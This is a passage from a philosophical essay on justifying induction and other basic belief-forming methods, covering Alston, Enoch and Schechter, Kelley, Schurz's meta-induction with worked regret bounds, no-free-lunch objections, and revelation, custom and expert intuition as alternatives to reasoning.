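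Formal learning theorists, whose work Henderson also describes, try to narrow the choice by adding goals, such as reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose someone knows that emeralds are either all green, or green up to some point and blue after it. If she guesses "all green" until she sees a blue one, she will change her mind at most once. If she guesses that they will turn blue at the hundredth, she may have to change her mind when the hundredth is green, and again when a later one is blue. This gives her a reason to make the usual guess, but only because she started with that list of possibilities.

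Huber applies the same approach to deduction. He argues that a deductive argument can justify induction as a means to one goal, and that an inductive argument can justify deduction as a means to another. If so, people who trust either kind of reasoning can use it to support the other, though someone who doubts both is no better off.

### No rational alternative

William Alston wanted a practical argument that would cover perception and memory as well as inference. He had concluded that a track record could support a crystal ball as easily as perception, and in his 1991 book *Perceiving God* he tried another approach, which he also applied to religious experience. Alston (1995), in *Reply to Critics*, restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

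1. Nobody can show that a basic source of belief is reliable without epistemic circularity.
2. If people exchanged their established ways of forming beliefs for others, they would be no better off, as far as they can tell.
3. So it is practically rational to keep the established ways.
4. Anyone who forms beliefs in a certain way is committed to regarding it as reliable.
5. So it is practically rational to regard the established ways as reliable.

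Alvin Plantinga objected that what it is rational for someone to do depends on her beliefs about how to reach her goals. If she already believes that perception is reliable, it is trivially rational for her to rely on it. If we set that belief aside, she has no reason to expect perception to lead her to the truth. Alston replied that he was thinking of someone who believes her senses are reliable, but realises that she can't show it and therefore shouldn't use that belief to decide whether to rely on them. She can still see that she has nothing to gain by switching.

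That seems a reasonable answer, but Alston had become dissatisfied with the argument, partly because of Plantinga's questions. People know that a practice is established only through perception, memory and inference. Alston doubted that this made the argument circular, since someone can use her eyes to gather premises without assuming that it is practically rational to use them. But the argument still didn't give anyone a neutral position from which to judge every way of forming beliefs, so he saw no advantage in it over simply continuing to use the ways people already have.

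Alston was now inclined to "ditch" the argument for something simpler. On this view, people start with whatever ways of forming beliefs they have, remove contradictions where they can, and in extreme cases abandon one of these ways to keep the rest consistent. This is close to Neurath's picture of sailors repairing their ship at sea, and it has the same drawback, that beliefs can be consistent and still false.

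### Enoch and Schechter's two conditions

Enoch and Schechter think that an argument like Reichenbach's can explain epistemic justification as well as practical justification. If a goal is optional, someone with no promising way to reach it can give it up. But they think that people rationally ought to pursue some projects, such as making sense of the world, deciding what to do, planning ahead and evaluating their own thinking. They propose that a person is justified in using a method as basic if there is a project that she is rationally required to pursue, and:

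- **(i)** she can succeed in the project by using the method; and
- **(ii)** she cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

They call a method "ineffective" if she can't succeed in the project by using it. Condition (ii) therefore requires only that this method would work for her if any method would, which is what Reichenbach claimed for induction. Other methods may work too. "Can" has roughly its everyday meaning, as in "she can swim", so it concerns what she is able to do in circumstances fairly like her own. To succeed, she has to do well enough to make the project worthwhile, but she doesn't have to do it perfectly. The justification is only prima facie, so further evidence can defeat it.

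Their main example is inference to the best explanation. A man who comes home to a broken window and empty drawers infers that someone has burgled him, because nothing else explains what he sees so well. The required project is understanding the world, and people can understand a good deal of it by inferring in this way, so the method meets condition (i). It also meets condition (ii) because, given how human minds work, if it failed, similar methods would presumably fail too, leaving people no other way to understand the world. There may be possible worlds where mystics grasp the explanation of everything in a flash, but Enoch and Schechter consider such worlds too remote to matter.

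Modus ponens qualifies because people need it for planning. Someone who has decided to take the bus if it rains must be able to conclude, when it rains, that she should take the bus. Planning doesn't require the fallacy that Haack called modus morons. Inference to the third worst explanation fails condition (i), because nobody could understand much by using it. Counter-induction fails too, even if its users depend on it so heavily that they could achieve nothing without it, because they can't succeed by using it. A method that ranks explanations slightly differently from ours may well pass, and Enoch and Schechter accept both methods as justified.

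These conditions exclude more bad methods than Reichenbach's argument did, but mostly because of condition (i), which his argument didn't use. He only needed to show that induction would succeed if any method did. To apply condition (i), we also have to know that people can succeed by using the method, and we seem to learn this about inference to the best explanation largely by inferring the best explanation of our successes.

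Enoch and Schechter reply that a person doesn't need to know that her methods meet the conditions in order to be justified. They also accept that someone deceived by an evil demon might be unjustified in using the same methods we do, even though she isn't to blame. Their account may explain well why people are justified when their methods can succeed, but it won't reassure anyone who wonders whether their own methods can.

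### Whether a useful method gives true beliefs

A more basic objection is that this only shows reasoning to be useful, which gives people a practical reason to rely on it but no epistemic one. Enoch and Schechter reply that their conditions require much more than usefulness, since they cover only methods people can't do without in projects they can't give up. The conditions also apply only to basic methods. A person who adopts a strange method because of a bribe or threat has reasoned their way to it, so it isn't basic for them.

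Enoch and Schechter also appeal to epistemic responsibility. The blind man has no evidence that the trail leads to safety, and following a mountain path without any would normally be reckless. But he is not being irresponsible, since he has no other hope. They argue that someone who uses the only kind of method that could succeed in a required project is also being responsible, and this is what they mean by "epistemically justified".

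The comparison supports Enoch and Schechter less than it first seems to. The blind man acts responsibly in *walking* along the trail, but they agree that he isn't justified in *believing* that it leads to safety. They point out that he doesn't need that belief to survive, and that survival isn't a rationally required project. But inference to the best explanation produces beliefs, so we need to know why its being indispensable would justify them.

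McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, argue this point with an example. Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe anything she chooses. A demon with a terrible voice threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She clearly ought to make herself believe it, but she would have no epistemic justification for the belief, because the threat has nothing to do with how he sounds. They conclude that any explanation of why a basic method justifies beliefs must appeal to some positive connection with truth.

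This makes it harder to rely on responsibility. Hallie would be acting very responsibly in the moral sense if she believed the demon could sing. To explain why she would still be *epistemically* irresponsible, we apparently have to say that she wasn't trying to believe what is true. But then the connection with truth, rather than her need for the belief, explains the justification.

McPherson and Plunkett criticize a later argument of Enoch's, that people are justified in believing in objective moral facts because they can't deliberate about what to do without believing in them. McPherson and Plunkett imagine Sparky, an artificial intelligence that receives the same sensory evidence as a woman called Sally and reasons about it the same way, but can't deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's view, Sally has a justification that Sparky lacks for believing in moral facts, although they have almost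 the same evidence.

In another of their examples, Marjorie has strong but misleading evidence that her decisions never affect what she does. If she accepted this, deliberating would be pointless. On Enoch's view, her need to deliberate therefore gives her some justification for believing that her decisions have effects. It would be strange if that need could be weighed against her evidence.

Inference to the best explanation is less vulnerable to these objections. Enoch and Schechter point out that nobody counts as a successful explainer if all her beliefs are wildly wrong, so the project of explaining already has some connection with truth. McPherson and Plunkett accept that being indispensable to an epistemic project could justify a method without breaking their rule.

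### Kelley's restriction to inquiry

Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, builds on this concession. "Zetetic" means "to do with inquiry". For Kelley, the projects that matter are part of being a successful inquirer, someone whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Deciding what to do is one such project. If I want to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms, I may have to decide whether to try the farmers' market and how to get there, and those decisions are part of finding the answer. Eating and sleeping don't count, because they only make inquiry possible.

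Enoch and Schechter considered allowing only epistemic projects, but thought this would leave out some methods they wanted to justify, such as relying on intuitions about what one ought to do. Kelley replies that if people need such intuitions to decide what to do, they also need them for inquiry.

A method could still help inquiry as a whole while producing false beliefs itself. Kelley therefore requires that whatever makes a basic method justified must also be some reason to think it reliable, and argues that being indispensable to inquiry meets this requirement:

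1. If a method that inquirers can't do without were unreliable, they would normally notice and stop relying on it, and few of them would then succeed.
2. Many people do succeed in their inquiries.
3. So methods that inquirers can't do without are normally reliable.

Premise 1 is plausible for errors that come to light, but not for a fault that every available check shares. Kelley allows for such exceptions, and says that the argument gives only some reason to think these methods reliable, which other evidence could outweigh. Premise 2 assumes that no demon is deceiving us all. Most of us accept it because we have found out many things, but we compiled that track record with the methods in question. A sceptic who rejected Alston's list of goldfinches will reject this premise too. Someone who accepts the list already has evidence that her methods are reliable, though she may still want Kelley's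 account to explain what justified her in using them before she had a list.

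## Following whichever method has the best record

Reichenbach never worked out how people who had used induction to discover a clairvoyant's talent could then predict as well as she did. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, has worked this out with meta-induction, his name for applying induction to methods of prediction instead of events. A meta-inductivist checks how well each available method has done so far and gives more weight to the successful ones. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that a method will be reliable, but he argues that we can prove meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best method we have, whatever happens.

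### The prediction game

Schurz treats prediction as a game with endless rounds. Suppose Mina wants to know every evening how likely it is to rain the next day. She can consult a weather service, an almanac and a fortune-teller, which make up her "pool" of methods. She has to see their predictions and keep their scores, but she doesn't have to understand how they work. A method that gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. A method's success rate is its average score so far.

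Copying whichever method is in the lead can go badly wrong, as Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Suppose Mina has only two methods, one that always predicts rain and one that never does. She copies the first and the day is dry, so she switches to the second and it rains. If the weather keeps alternating like this, she will be wrong every day, although each method is right half the time. Any rule for choosing between the methods can fail this way if she has to answer yes or no. She can protect herself by mixing their predictions and giving a percentage chance of rain.

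The rule that Schurz first discussed weights each method by its lead over Mina, which is the number of points by which its total score exceeds hers. Methods that are behind her get no weight. Suppose that she has 70 points after 100 days:

| Method | Total score | Lead over Mina | Weight | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 80 | 10 | 10/14 | 80% |
| Almanac | 74 | 4 | 4/14 | 45% |
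| Fortune-teller | 55 | −15 | 0 | 10% |

Her own prediction is (10 × 80 + 4 × 45) ÷ 14, or 70 per cent. She keeps scoring the fortune-teller too, and will start using his predictions again if his total overtakes hers.

### Why Mina can't fall far behind

Let K be the number of methods in the pool and n the number of rounds so far. For every possible sequence of events:

best success rate in the pool − Mina's success rate ≤ √(K / n)

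Her average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The proof is short:

1. Mina's mixed prediction scores at least as well as the average score of the methods in the mix, weighted as she weighted them. (This holds for any way of scoring errors that doesn't penalise averaging.)
2. Multiply each method's change in lead during a round by the lead it had before, counting negative leads as zero. By step 1, these products add up to zero or less.
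3. If a lead of L changes by r, its square becomes L² + 2Lr + r². When we add up the squares for all the methods, the middle terms come to zero or less by step 2, and each r² is at most 1. So the sum of the squared leads grows by at most K per round.
4. After n rounds the sum is at most K × n, so no lead can exceed √(Kn). Dividing by n gives the bound.

The proof makes no assumption about the weather. Any weather that hurts Mina must also hurt the methods she relied on, and so reduce their leads.

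With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this rule could leave her 0.1 per round behind. She can get a better guarantee if she makes each method's weight shrink exponentially as its errors add up. If she knows the number of rounds in advance and chooses the best rate of shrinkage, then:

best success rate in the pool − Mina's success rate ≤ √(ln K / 2n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(2.303 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.034. If the best method averages 0.8, Mina will average at least 0.766. Each extra point of total error reduces a method's weight by about 13 per cent, so a method 50 points behind another has about 1/900 of its weight. If Mina doesn't know how long the game will last, Schurz's bound is 1.77 × √(ln K / n), or about 0.085 here.

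The size of the pool makes surprisingly little difference to the first of these exponential bounds:

| Methods in the pool | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

With this approach, Mina will average at least 0.966 over 1,000 rounds if one of her ten methods is a clairvoyant who is always right. The approach also helps with making no prediction, the option that Reichenbach's table left out. Mina can add a method that always says 50 per cent, and she will then never do much worse than someone who refuses to predict.

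The guarantee also excludes some of the foolish rules that met Reichenbach's standard. One of them swapped deaths and survivals for the first million cases of mushroom poisoning. If four fifths of the victims die, that rule scores about 0.36 per case less than a rule that uses the observed rate. This difference is more than ten times the shortfall allowed after 1,000 cases.

The rule's guarantee is less helpful for any single prediction. If Mina followed the rule for 1,000 rounds and then predicted the opposite of what it recommended tomorrow, she would lower her average by only about 0.001. Sterkenburg suggests defining the best rule as the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall, and counting other rules' predictions as justified to the extent that their guarantees match it. This seems reasonable, but it adds a standard for choosing between rules, and Mina could still be completely wrong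 tomorrow.

### From the record of induction to its justification

So far the argument supports meta-induction but not ordinary induction. Schurz then observes that in many fields some inductive method has been much more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse hasn't been true in any field. Meta-induction therefore currently gives most of its weight to inductive methods. Schurz concludes that we are justified in continuing to favour them, and that this isn't circular, because the justification of meta-induction didn't depend on the record of inductive methods.

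Pettigrew (2024), in *Review of Gerhard Schurz Optimality Justifications*, stresses that following whichever method has the best record supports induction only in the areas where induction has done well. This policy also leaves open whether another method has a better record, and Pitts (2022) points out that believers in prophecy have appealed to records too.

Sterkenburg thinks the second step needs a very strong record. Suppose science has earned twenty times as much weight as each of 100 rivals. It still has only a sixth of the total, so if the rivals agree, they will largely determine Mina's prediction. She is justified in following science alone only if it has done so much better than all its rivals together that her prediction nearly matches its own. It is plausible that science has such a record for eclipses, but less so for share prices.

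Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objects that even a close match isn't enough. If someone predicts by flipping a coin and happens to agree with a careful scientist, the agreement doesn't justify flipping coins. Induction succeeds, when it does, because of how the world is, not because it resembles meta-induction. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that the principle Henderson attacks is too strong, but says he needs only a much weaker one. I think Mina can avoid most of this dispute by following the weighted prediction itself. She then doesn't need to show that justification passes from one method to another, though she also can't claim to have justified induction as a method in its own right.

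Schurz grants that the best available method may be barely better than guessing, in which case Mina should use its yes-or-no predictions without *believing* them. He therefore has the methods predict probabilities instead. He argues that if Mina has to act on some set of probabilities, it is rational for her to adopt the ones meta-induction gives as her degrees of belief, because people's beliefs should agree with the way they act.

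This reason for belief also looks practical, but it is more closely connected to truth than Hallie's reason for believing that a demon sounded like Ray Charles. Her belief would have prevented torture however the demon sounded, whereas Mina's rule is good only because of how it scores for accuracy. Sterkenburg therefore counts the justification as epistemic. It is still weaker than most people want, because a rule can do nearly as well as the best method and still do badly.

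### Infinite and growing pools

Mina's guarantee depends on the pool being finite. Suppose it contained a fortune-teller for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Whatever happened, one of them would have been right every day. But if it rained whenever Mina gave rain a chance of 50 per cent or less, and stayed dry whenever she gave it more, she would never score above 0.5. Arnold (2010) proved in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* that meta-induction no longer works against infinitely many alternatives, and doubted that it could fully solve Hume's problem.

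Schurz replies that people can keep track of only finitely many methods, and that a method nobody can consult is useless. But people also invent new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in a companion paper on the pool of strategies, argues that Schurz therefore needs a guarantee for a growing pool. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, cites a theorem from his 2019 book that provides one, as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

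The formula for a fixed pool suggests why the rate of growth matters. If K doubled every round, ln K would grow in proportion to n, and the bound would stay at about 0.59. If K grew only as fast as n², there would be a million methods after 1,000 rounds and 100 million after 10,000, but the bound would still fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

Unequal starting weights can work even for some infinite pools of methods. Suppose Mina lists the methods and gives the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, then updates these weights by Bayes' theorem. If a method starts with weight w, the probability she gives to any whole sequence of events is at least w times the probability that the method gave it. Similarly, a saver who puts a tenth of her money in one account and leaves it there always has at least a tenth of what she would have had by putting all of it there. If the penalty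 for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, Mina's total penalty exceeds the method's by at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers using this to match every method that a computer could run. The difficulty is that no computer could run the resulting mixture. Hilary Putnam's argument from 1963 shows why no program could do the job:

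1. Take any program that predicts wet and dry days.
2. Each day, work out its prediction and choose the outcome to which it gives a probability of 50 per cent or less.
3. A computer can generate this sequence, so some other program predicts it perfectly.
4. The first program never learns it.

So no usable method can do as well as every other method people might use. Schurz's restriction to a limited pool seems fair, since nobody could have avoided one. But the guarantee is then only as good as the methods in the pool. He says himself that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to choose from, and recommends that people keep looking for better ones.

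### Justified only for now

Even if induction has an excellent record today, a rival may overtake it next year, and Mina will then follow the rival. Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz can justify following induction's present predictions, but not a policy of following induction in the future. He still considers this an important result, because people most need to know whether to rely on science or on something else now.

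Schurz readily accepts the part of the objection that says the justification depends on present evidence and could be overturned by later evidence, because the same is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously the complaint that Mina's game covers only the next event, whereas people also use induction to predict events far ahead.

Schurz answers that methods can compete in more games, such as predicting events fifty rounds ahead instead of one, or "predicting" past events that nobody used to design the methods. For example, climate scientists can test forecasts of ice ages, which come about every 100,000 years, against temperatures they infer from oxygen isotopes in old layers of Greenland ice. Inferring those temperatures is also inductive, but he says that kind of inference has its own record of success on a different question.

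He also looks for a property called exchangeability, which probabilities have if they depend on how often something has happened and not on the order or the time. If two of the three balls someone has seen were red, the probability that another is red should be the same whichever two they were and whichever ball comes next. Schurz argues that Mina may believe her probabilities have this property if they pass three tests:

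- they come out nearly exchangeable in all the games so far;
- those games covered many different sequences and lengths of time, so that nobody could have rigged the result;
- the pool included a simple inductive rule, plus methods that always predict one outcome.

The last group is meant to detect change. Suppose the chance of a tornado will jump from 10 to 90 per cent in fifty years. A rule that projects the present rate will do well over short periods and badly over long ones, while a method that always predicts tornadoes will do the opposite. Mina's probabilities will then depend on how far ahead she looks, and she will see that they aren't exchangeable.

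This answer works well for periods that people can test often, but the guarantee is weak when there have been few tests. With ten methods (K) and only eight intervals of 100,000 years (n), the bound of √(ln K / 2n) allows an average shortfall of 0.38. Schurz also concedes that no record can cover the infinite future. He thinks meta-induction can support "all ravens are black" for as long as anyone can assess such predictions. But to conclude that salt will *always* dissolve in water, he thinks we have to infer a law of nature that explains why it has done so up to now.

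### Rivals with the same record

A rule that follows induction until midnight tonight and counter-induction afterwards has the same record as induction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that meta-induction therefore can't single out induction, even for now. If Mina had only these two methods in her pool, both with perfect records of predicting the sunrise, she would have to give tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 50 per cent.

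Tomoji Shogenji had raised a similar problem and suggested a solution. If Mina allows one such rule, she should also allow the rules that switch on Tuesday, on Wednesday and so on. Only one of them switches tonight, so nearly all of them still predict a sunrise. Schurz answers that this works only for rules that switch once. If rules can switch any number of times, only half of them will predict a sunrise tomorrow.

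Schurz makes two replies. First, he says he was comparing induction with methods that people have really used, such as astrology, and nobody has used the midnight rule. That is true, but anyone can work out what its record would have been. His second, more interesting reply is that Mina can leave switching rules out of the pool and keep score only for basic methods, such as induction and counter-induction. A version of the theorem guarantees that she will do nearly as well in the long run as any rule that switches between the basic methods, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

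However, Mina still has to decide which methods are basic. Suppose her neighbour starts with the midnight rule and its opposite. From his point of view, ordinary induction is the rule that switches at midnight. He gets the same long-run guarantee as she does, and he expects no sunrise tomorrow. If the sun rises, he will soon correct himself, but tonight the theorem gives no reason to prefer her prediction to his.

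Schurz would prefer her methods because they are simpler, meaning that a shorter computer program can describe them. Bakshi objects that anyone who excludes complicated methods for this reason assumes that the world won't follow one of them, which is the kind of inductive assumption Schurz wanted to avoid. I find this the most convincing objection to the second step. It applies Goodman's riddle to methods, and a record of success can't solve the riddle for them any more than it could for emeralds.

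Bakshi also asks how we can recognise induction. Sterkenburg replies that it is enough to identify it with scientific method, which people can tell apart from horoscopes without an exact definition. Schurz and Paul Thorn appeal instead to John Norton's theory that particular facts about a subject make particular inductions good. Bakshi thinks this theory conflicts with meta-induction. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms the same kind of crystals as barium chloride. Norton could call this a good inference because of what chemists knew about crystals, but it had no record of success, so meta-induction would have no basis for favouring it.

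### Averaging over every possible world

Computer scientists have results that seem to rule out any general defence of a method. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all methods do equally well on average over every possible sequence of events. Suppose that today is sunny, and compare a method that always predicts the same weather as the day before with one that always predicts the opposite. Over the next two days, they make this many correct predictions:

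| Next two days | Same as the day before | Opposite of the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| Sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, sun | 0 | 2 |
| Rain, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The theorems do not apply to clairvoyants, and whether they hold depends on how we score predictions. They hold for yes-or-no answers and for Mina's percentages with the scores she uses, so her average score over all possible sequences is no better than a fortune-teller's.

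Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that the average gives every sequence the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each day's weather is decided by a fair coin toss. Someone who assumed this would still give rain a 50 per cent chance after 1,000 dry days. Wolpert denies that the theorems depend on that assumption and offers a version that averages over all possible prior probabilities instead. Schurz replies that this second average also gives every sequence the same weight.

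On that weighting, the worlds in which one method does better than another in the long run have a total probability of zero. Schurz points out that there are still infinitely many of them, and that they are the only worlds where intelligent prediction can succeed, so we shouldn't exclude them from the start.

Schurz finds Mina's strategy harder to defend in the short run. She succeeds in regular worlds but falls slightly short in many irregular ones, and on Wolpert's average the gains and shortfalls cancel out. He thinks the shortfalls are worth accepting because she does well wherever her methods allow it and avoids heavy losses elsewhere.

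Schurz seems to be right that the theorems don't refute his guarantee, which compares Mina with her own methods in each world separately. A sceptic about induction also doesn't have to accept that all sequences are equally likely, since that too is a claim about the unobserved. But the guarantee doesn't make regular worlds any more likely. Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and lead to errors in others. Mina makes such assumptions when she chooses which methods to include in her pool.

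### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that Mina can't fall far behind uses algebra and ordinary deductive logic, so anyone who follows it has to make inferences such as modus ponens. Mina also has to remember the scores and see whether it rained, and Schurz says he assumes reliable records of past observations. His argument is therefore for someone who trusts deduction, perception and memory but doubts induction. Unlike Papineau's argument from the record of induction, the proof doesn't rely on induction, so it gives that person something new.

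In his 2024 book, *Optimality Justifications*, Schurz tries to extend the approach from induction to classical logic and inference to the best explanation, according to Pettigrew's review. He had argued in 2022 that we can translate the main non-classical logics into classical logic by adding operators to it. If so, people who use classical logic can express whatever users of those other logics can, which gives them a reason to prefer it to a more limited rival. But they have to reason logically to carry out and check the translations, so someone who doubted all deduction would have no more reason to accept this argument than to accept the proof that modus ponens is valid.

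Explanations need a separate defence because meta-induction supports only predictions. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be without believing that gravitational forces exist. Schurz allows her to infer such hidden causes only if her theory predicts as well as any other and its structure reappears in every rival that predicts equally well. Suppose that all the most successful theories of how peas inherit their colour include something that each plant passes on to its offspring. A biologist may then believe that such a thing exists, but not accept the details on which the theories disagree.

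## Revelation, tradition, intuition and authority as alternatives to reasoning

Mina kept scoring the fortune-teller in case he became the best predictor she had. Most people who trust a scripture, a custom, a hunch or a doctor have never kept scores like hers, yet they may do better than someone who tries to work everything out alone. That would be a problem for anyone who recommends explicit deliberation (step-by-step thinking about the question at hand), but it might not be for someone who recommends choosing methods by their results, since a person can be good at choosing methods and very bad at answering the questions themselves.

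### Religious experience and perception

Alston, in *Religious Experience Justifies Religious Belief*, uses the phrase "perception of God" for experiences that people take to be an awareness of God. A woman who seems to feel God comforting her may come to believe that he is, much as someone who seems to see a goldfinch comes to believe that one is there. In his 1991 book *Perceiving God*, Alston defended beliefs like hers by comparing them with beliefs from the senses:

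1. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.
2. It is still reasonable to form beliefs from the senses, because this is a long-established practice and nothing has discredited it.
3. Nobody can show that experiences of God are reliable without relying on them either.
4. Christians have long formed beliefs from such experiences, they have ways of rejecting false ones, and nothing has discredited this practice.
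5. So it is reasonable for Christians to continue.

Plantinga puts both practices "in the same leaky epistemological boat". Step 2 depends on Alston's practical argument, which he later wanted to drop. Turri's *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Perceiving God* also rejects the argument's move from practical to epistemic rationality. But if the senses need a different defence, a believer can ask why that defence doesn't cover her experiences too.

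Most critics accept that neither perception nor religious experience can be defended without circularity, but deny that the two are otherwise alike. If one person sees a goldfinch, others can look for it, and a camera should record it. Evan Fales, who debated Alston, argued that we can trust perception because of cross-checks like these, which experiences of God don't allow. Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, denies that religious experience informs people, as sight does, about a reality independent of experience.

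Alston thought critics apply a double standard if they demand a non-circular defence of religious experience but not of the senses. He accused critics who demand cross-checks of "epistemic imperialism", because such checks suit physical objects that behave in regular ways. Nobody else can observe a person's headache, but people don't doubt it for that reason. If God chooses when to appear, we shouldn't expect every observer to perceive him.

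Alston is right that a lack of cross-checks isn't evidence against religious experience. But without them, religious experience lacks a kind of evidence that supports the senses. Sight and touch could have contradicted each other on many occasions, and they mostly agree. This agreement won't persuade someone who doubts all perception, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether religious experience is as trustworthy as the senses.

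Religious experiences also seem to conflict. If four religions with equally good credentials give incompatible answers to a question, at least three of them are wrong. Alston replied by imagining one culture whose people see separate objects and another whose people see a continuous medium that is thicker in some places than in others. Each way of seeing works well in practice, and nobody has a neutral way to choose between them. Alston thought that people in each culture could reasonably keep relying on their own way of seeing. Perhaps they could, but they should surely become less confident that it is the right one. Alston conceded some of this in 1995, when he acknowledged that religious experience gives beliefs less justification than sense experience does.

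Norman Kretzmann objected that the senses usually force beliefs on people, whereas religious experience doesn't. Alston answered that his argument depended mainly on a practice being firmly established and not discredited. Adams (1994) agrees that people have to rely on established practices, as long as they try to reject those that are obviously or probably unreliable. This condition matters a lot because divination has been an established practice in most human societies, perhaps in all.

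### Oracles with good records

Some ancient believers tested oracles before trusting them. Herodotus tells how Croesus, a king in the sixth century BCE, sent messengers to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day after they set out, what he was doing. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron. The priestess at Delphi described the smell of this dish, so Croesus also consulted her about attacking Persia. She told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did, and he attacked and lost his own.

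Pitts uses this story to argue that meta-induction is much older than its name. In Cicero's *On Divination*, Cicero's brother Quintus makes the apparently Stoic argument that Delphi would never have received so many gifts if generations of people hadn't found its prophecies true. He admits that its reputation has faded because the prophecies no longer come true. Pitts finds similar reasoning in the Book of Numbers, where God complains that the Israelites still don't believe him after all the signs he has given them. *The Case Against Divination* observes that ancient defences of divination resemble modern philosophers' defences of science. These defenders of revelation cited its good record, so they were already appealing to evidence.

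Schurz says that induction has the best record so far. Pitts thinks this claim is awkward to defend because people have to rely on testimony for most of the past, and some of that testimony reports miracles and fulfilled prophecies. A historian who rejects these reports because such things don't happen is using induction to decide what belongs in the record that should support induction. Schurz asks for repeatable results and many independent witnesses, but Pitts replies that a one-time miracle could never meet this standard.

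A less question-begging way to assess the reports is to find out how often people report successes that didn't happen. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, asked 47 Yi adults in southwest China how often divination or magic works, and the average answer was 64 per cent. But of 76 Yi and Wa villagers, 96 per cent thought that some diviners were better than others, and people compared consulting several with getting a second opinion from a doctor. Hong and Henrich (2025), in *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination*, describe how practitioners evaluate outcomes and refine their methods.

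People can keep track of results and still overrate a worthless method if they hear about its successes more often than its failures. According to Hong's *Divination* (2025), this selective reporting helps to keep divination going. Suppose a diviner answers 600 yes-or-no questions by guessing and gets 300 right. If his clients talk about every success but only a third of the failures, their neighbours will hear of 300 successes and 100 failures and conclude that he is right 75 per cent of the time. To correct this, someone has to write down the predictions before anyone knows the results; talking to more clients won't help.

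### Manioc and the wisdom of custom

Custom can protect people even when nobody has kept a record. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, manioc (cassava), a root crop that can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of the day on this work.

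Henrich imagines a mother who tests which steps in preparing the roots are necessary. If she just boils them, they stop tasting bitter and nobody gets sick that week. She would sensibly conclude that she can skip the other steps, and her family would develop nerve damage or goitres years later. A week is too short to tell safe food from food that poisons people slowly. Henrich thinks she would do better to copy her elders, since she can't see what each step does.

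Sometimes it may help to misunderstand a custom. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked by making their choices random. Suppose there are two valleys and the caribou have learned to avoid the one where hunters last made a kill. A hunter who returns there will find nothing, while one who chooses at random will pick the right valley half the time. If the hunters had realised that the bones couldn't predict anything, they might have trusted their own judgement instead.

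Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are copying blindly. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the final wait affects the taste. She replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough and improves its texture. Mercier and Morin admit that people may have acquired this taste because they had always eaten the bread that way. Either way, liking the bread gives people a reason to wait, but the custom also protects them from a danger to their health that they don't know about.

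In *Reason isn't magic*, Hoffman objects that the manioc story compares a day's untrained thought with centuries of trial and error, in a case chosen because the harm is so hard to notice. This is a fair objection to using the story to discredit reasoning in general. Growers have also thought a lot about the crop. In *Cassava*, Wooding and Peña (2024) found more than 70 varieties in Peruvian gardens, some much more poisonous than others, and describe how growers track and selectively breed them.

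Custom helps less when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people often need to know why a technique works in order to adapt it. Hans Rosling, in a passage quoted by a reader of Mercier and Morin, describes an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in 1981 as a district doctor. The local people knew they had to process cassava for three days, but they had never heard of anyone being poisoned. After a bad harvest, the government offered high prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields. They knew the rule but not how much they risked by breaking it, and it took an investigation to find out.

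Customs also survive for reasons other than being right. Hong mentions bloodletting, which healers in many parts of the world practised for centuries although it usually did patients no good and often harmed them. A villager who trusted every old custom would have processed her manioc properly but also let a healer bleed her. She couldn't have worked out which custom to keep from how old each one was.

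### Expert intuition and statistical formulas

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied experts at work, interviewed a fire commander who had led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The room was too hot and too quiet, and the commander ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The commander attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein thought the commander had learned from years of experience what such a fire should be like, so he noticed that something was wrong before he could explain it. If he had stopped to deliberate, the crew might have died.

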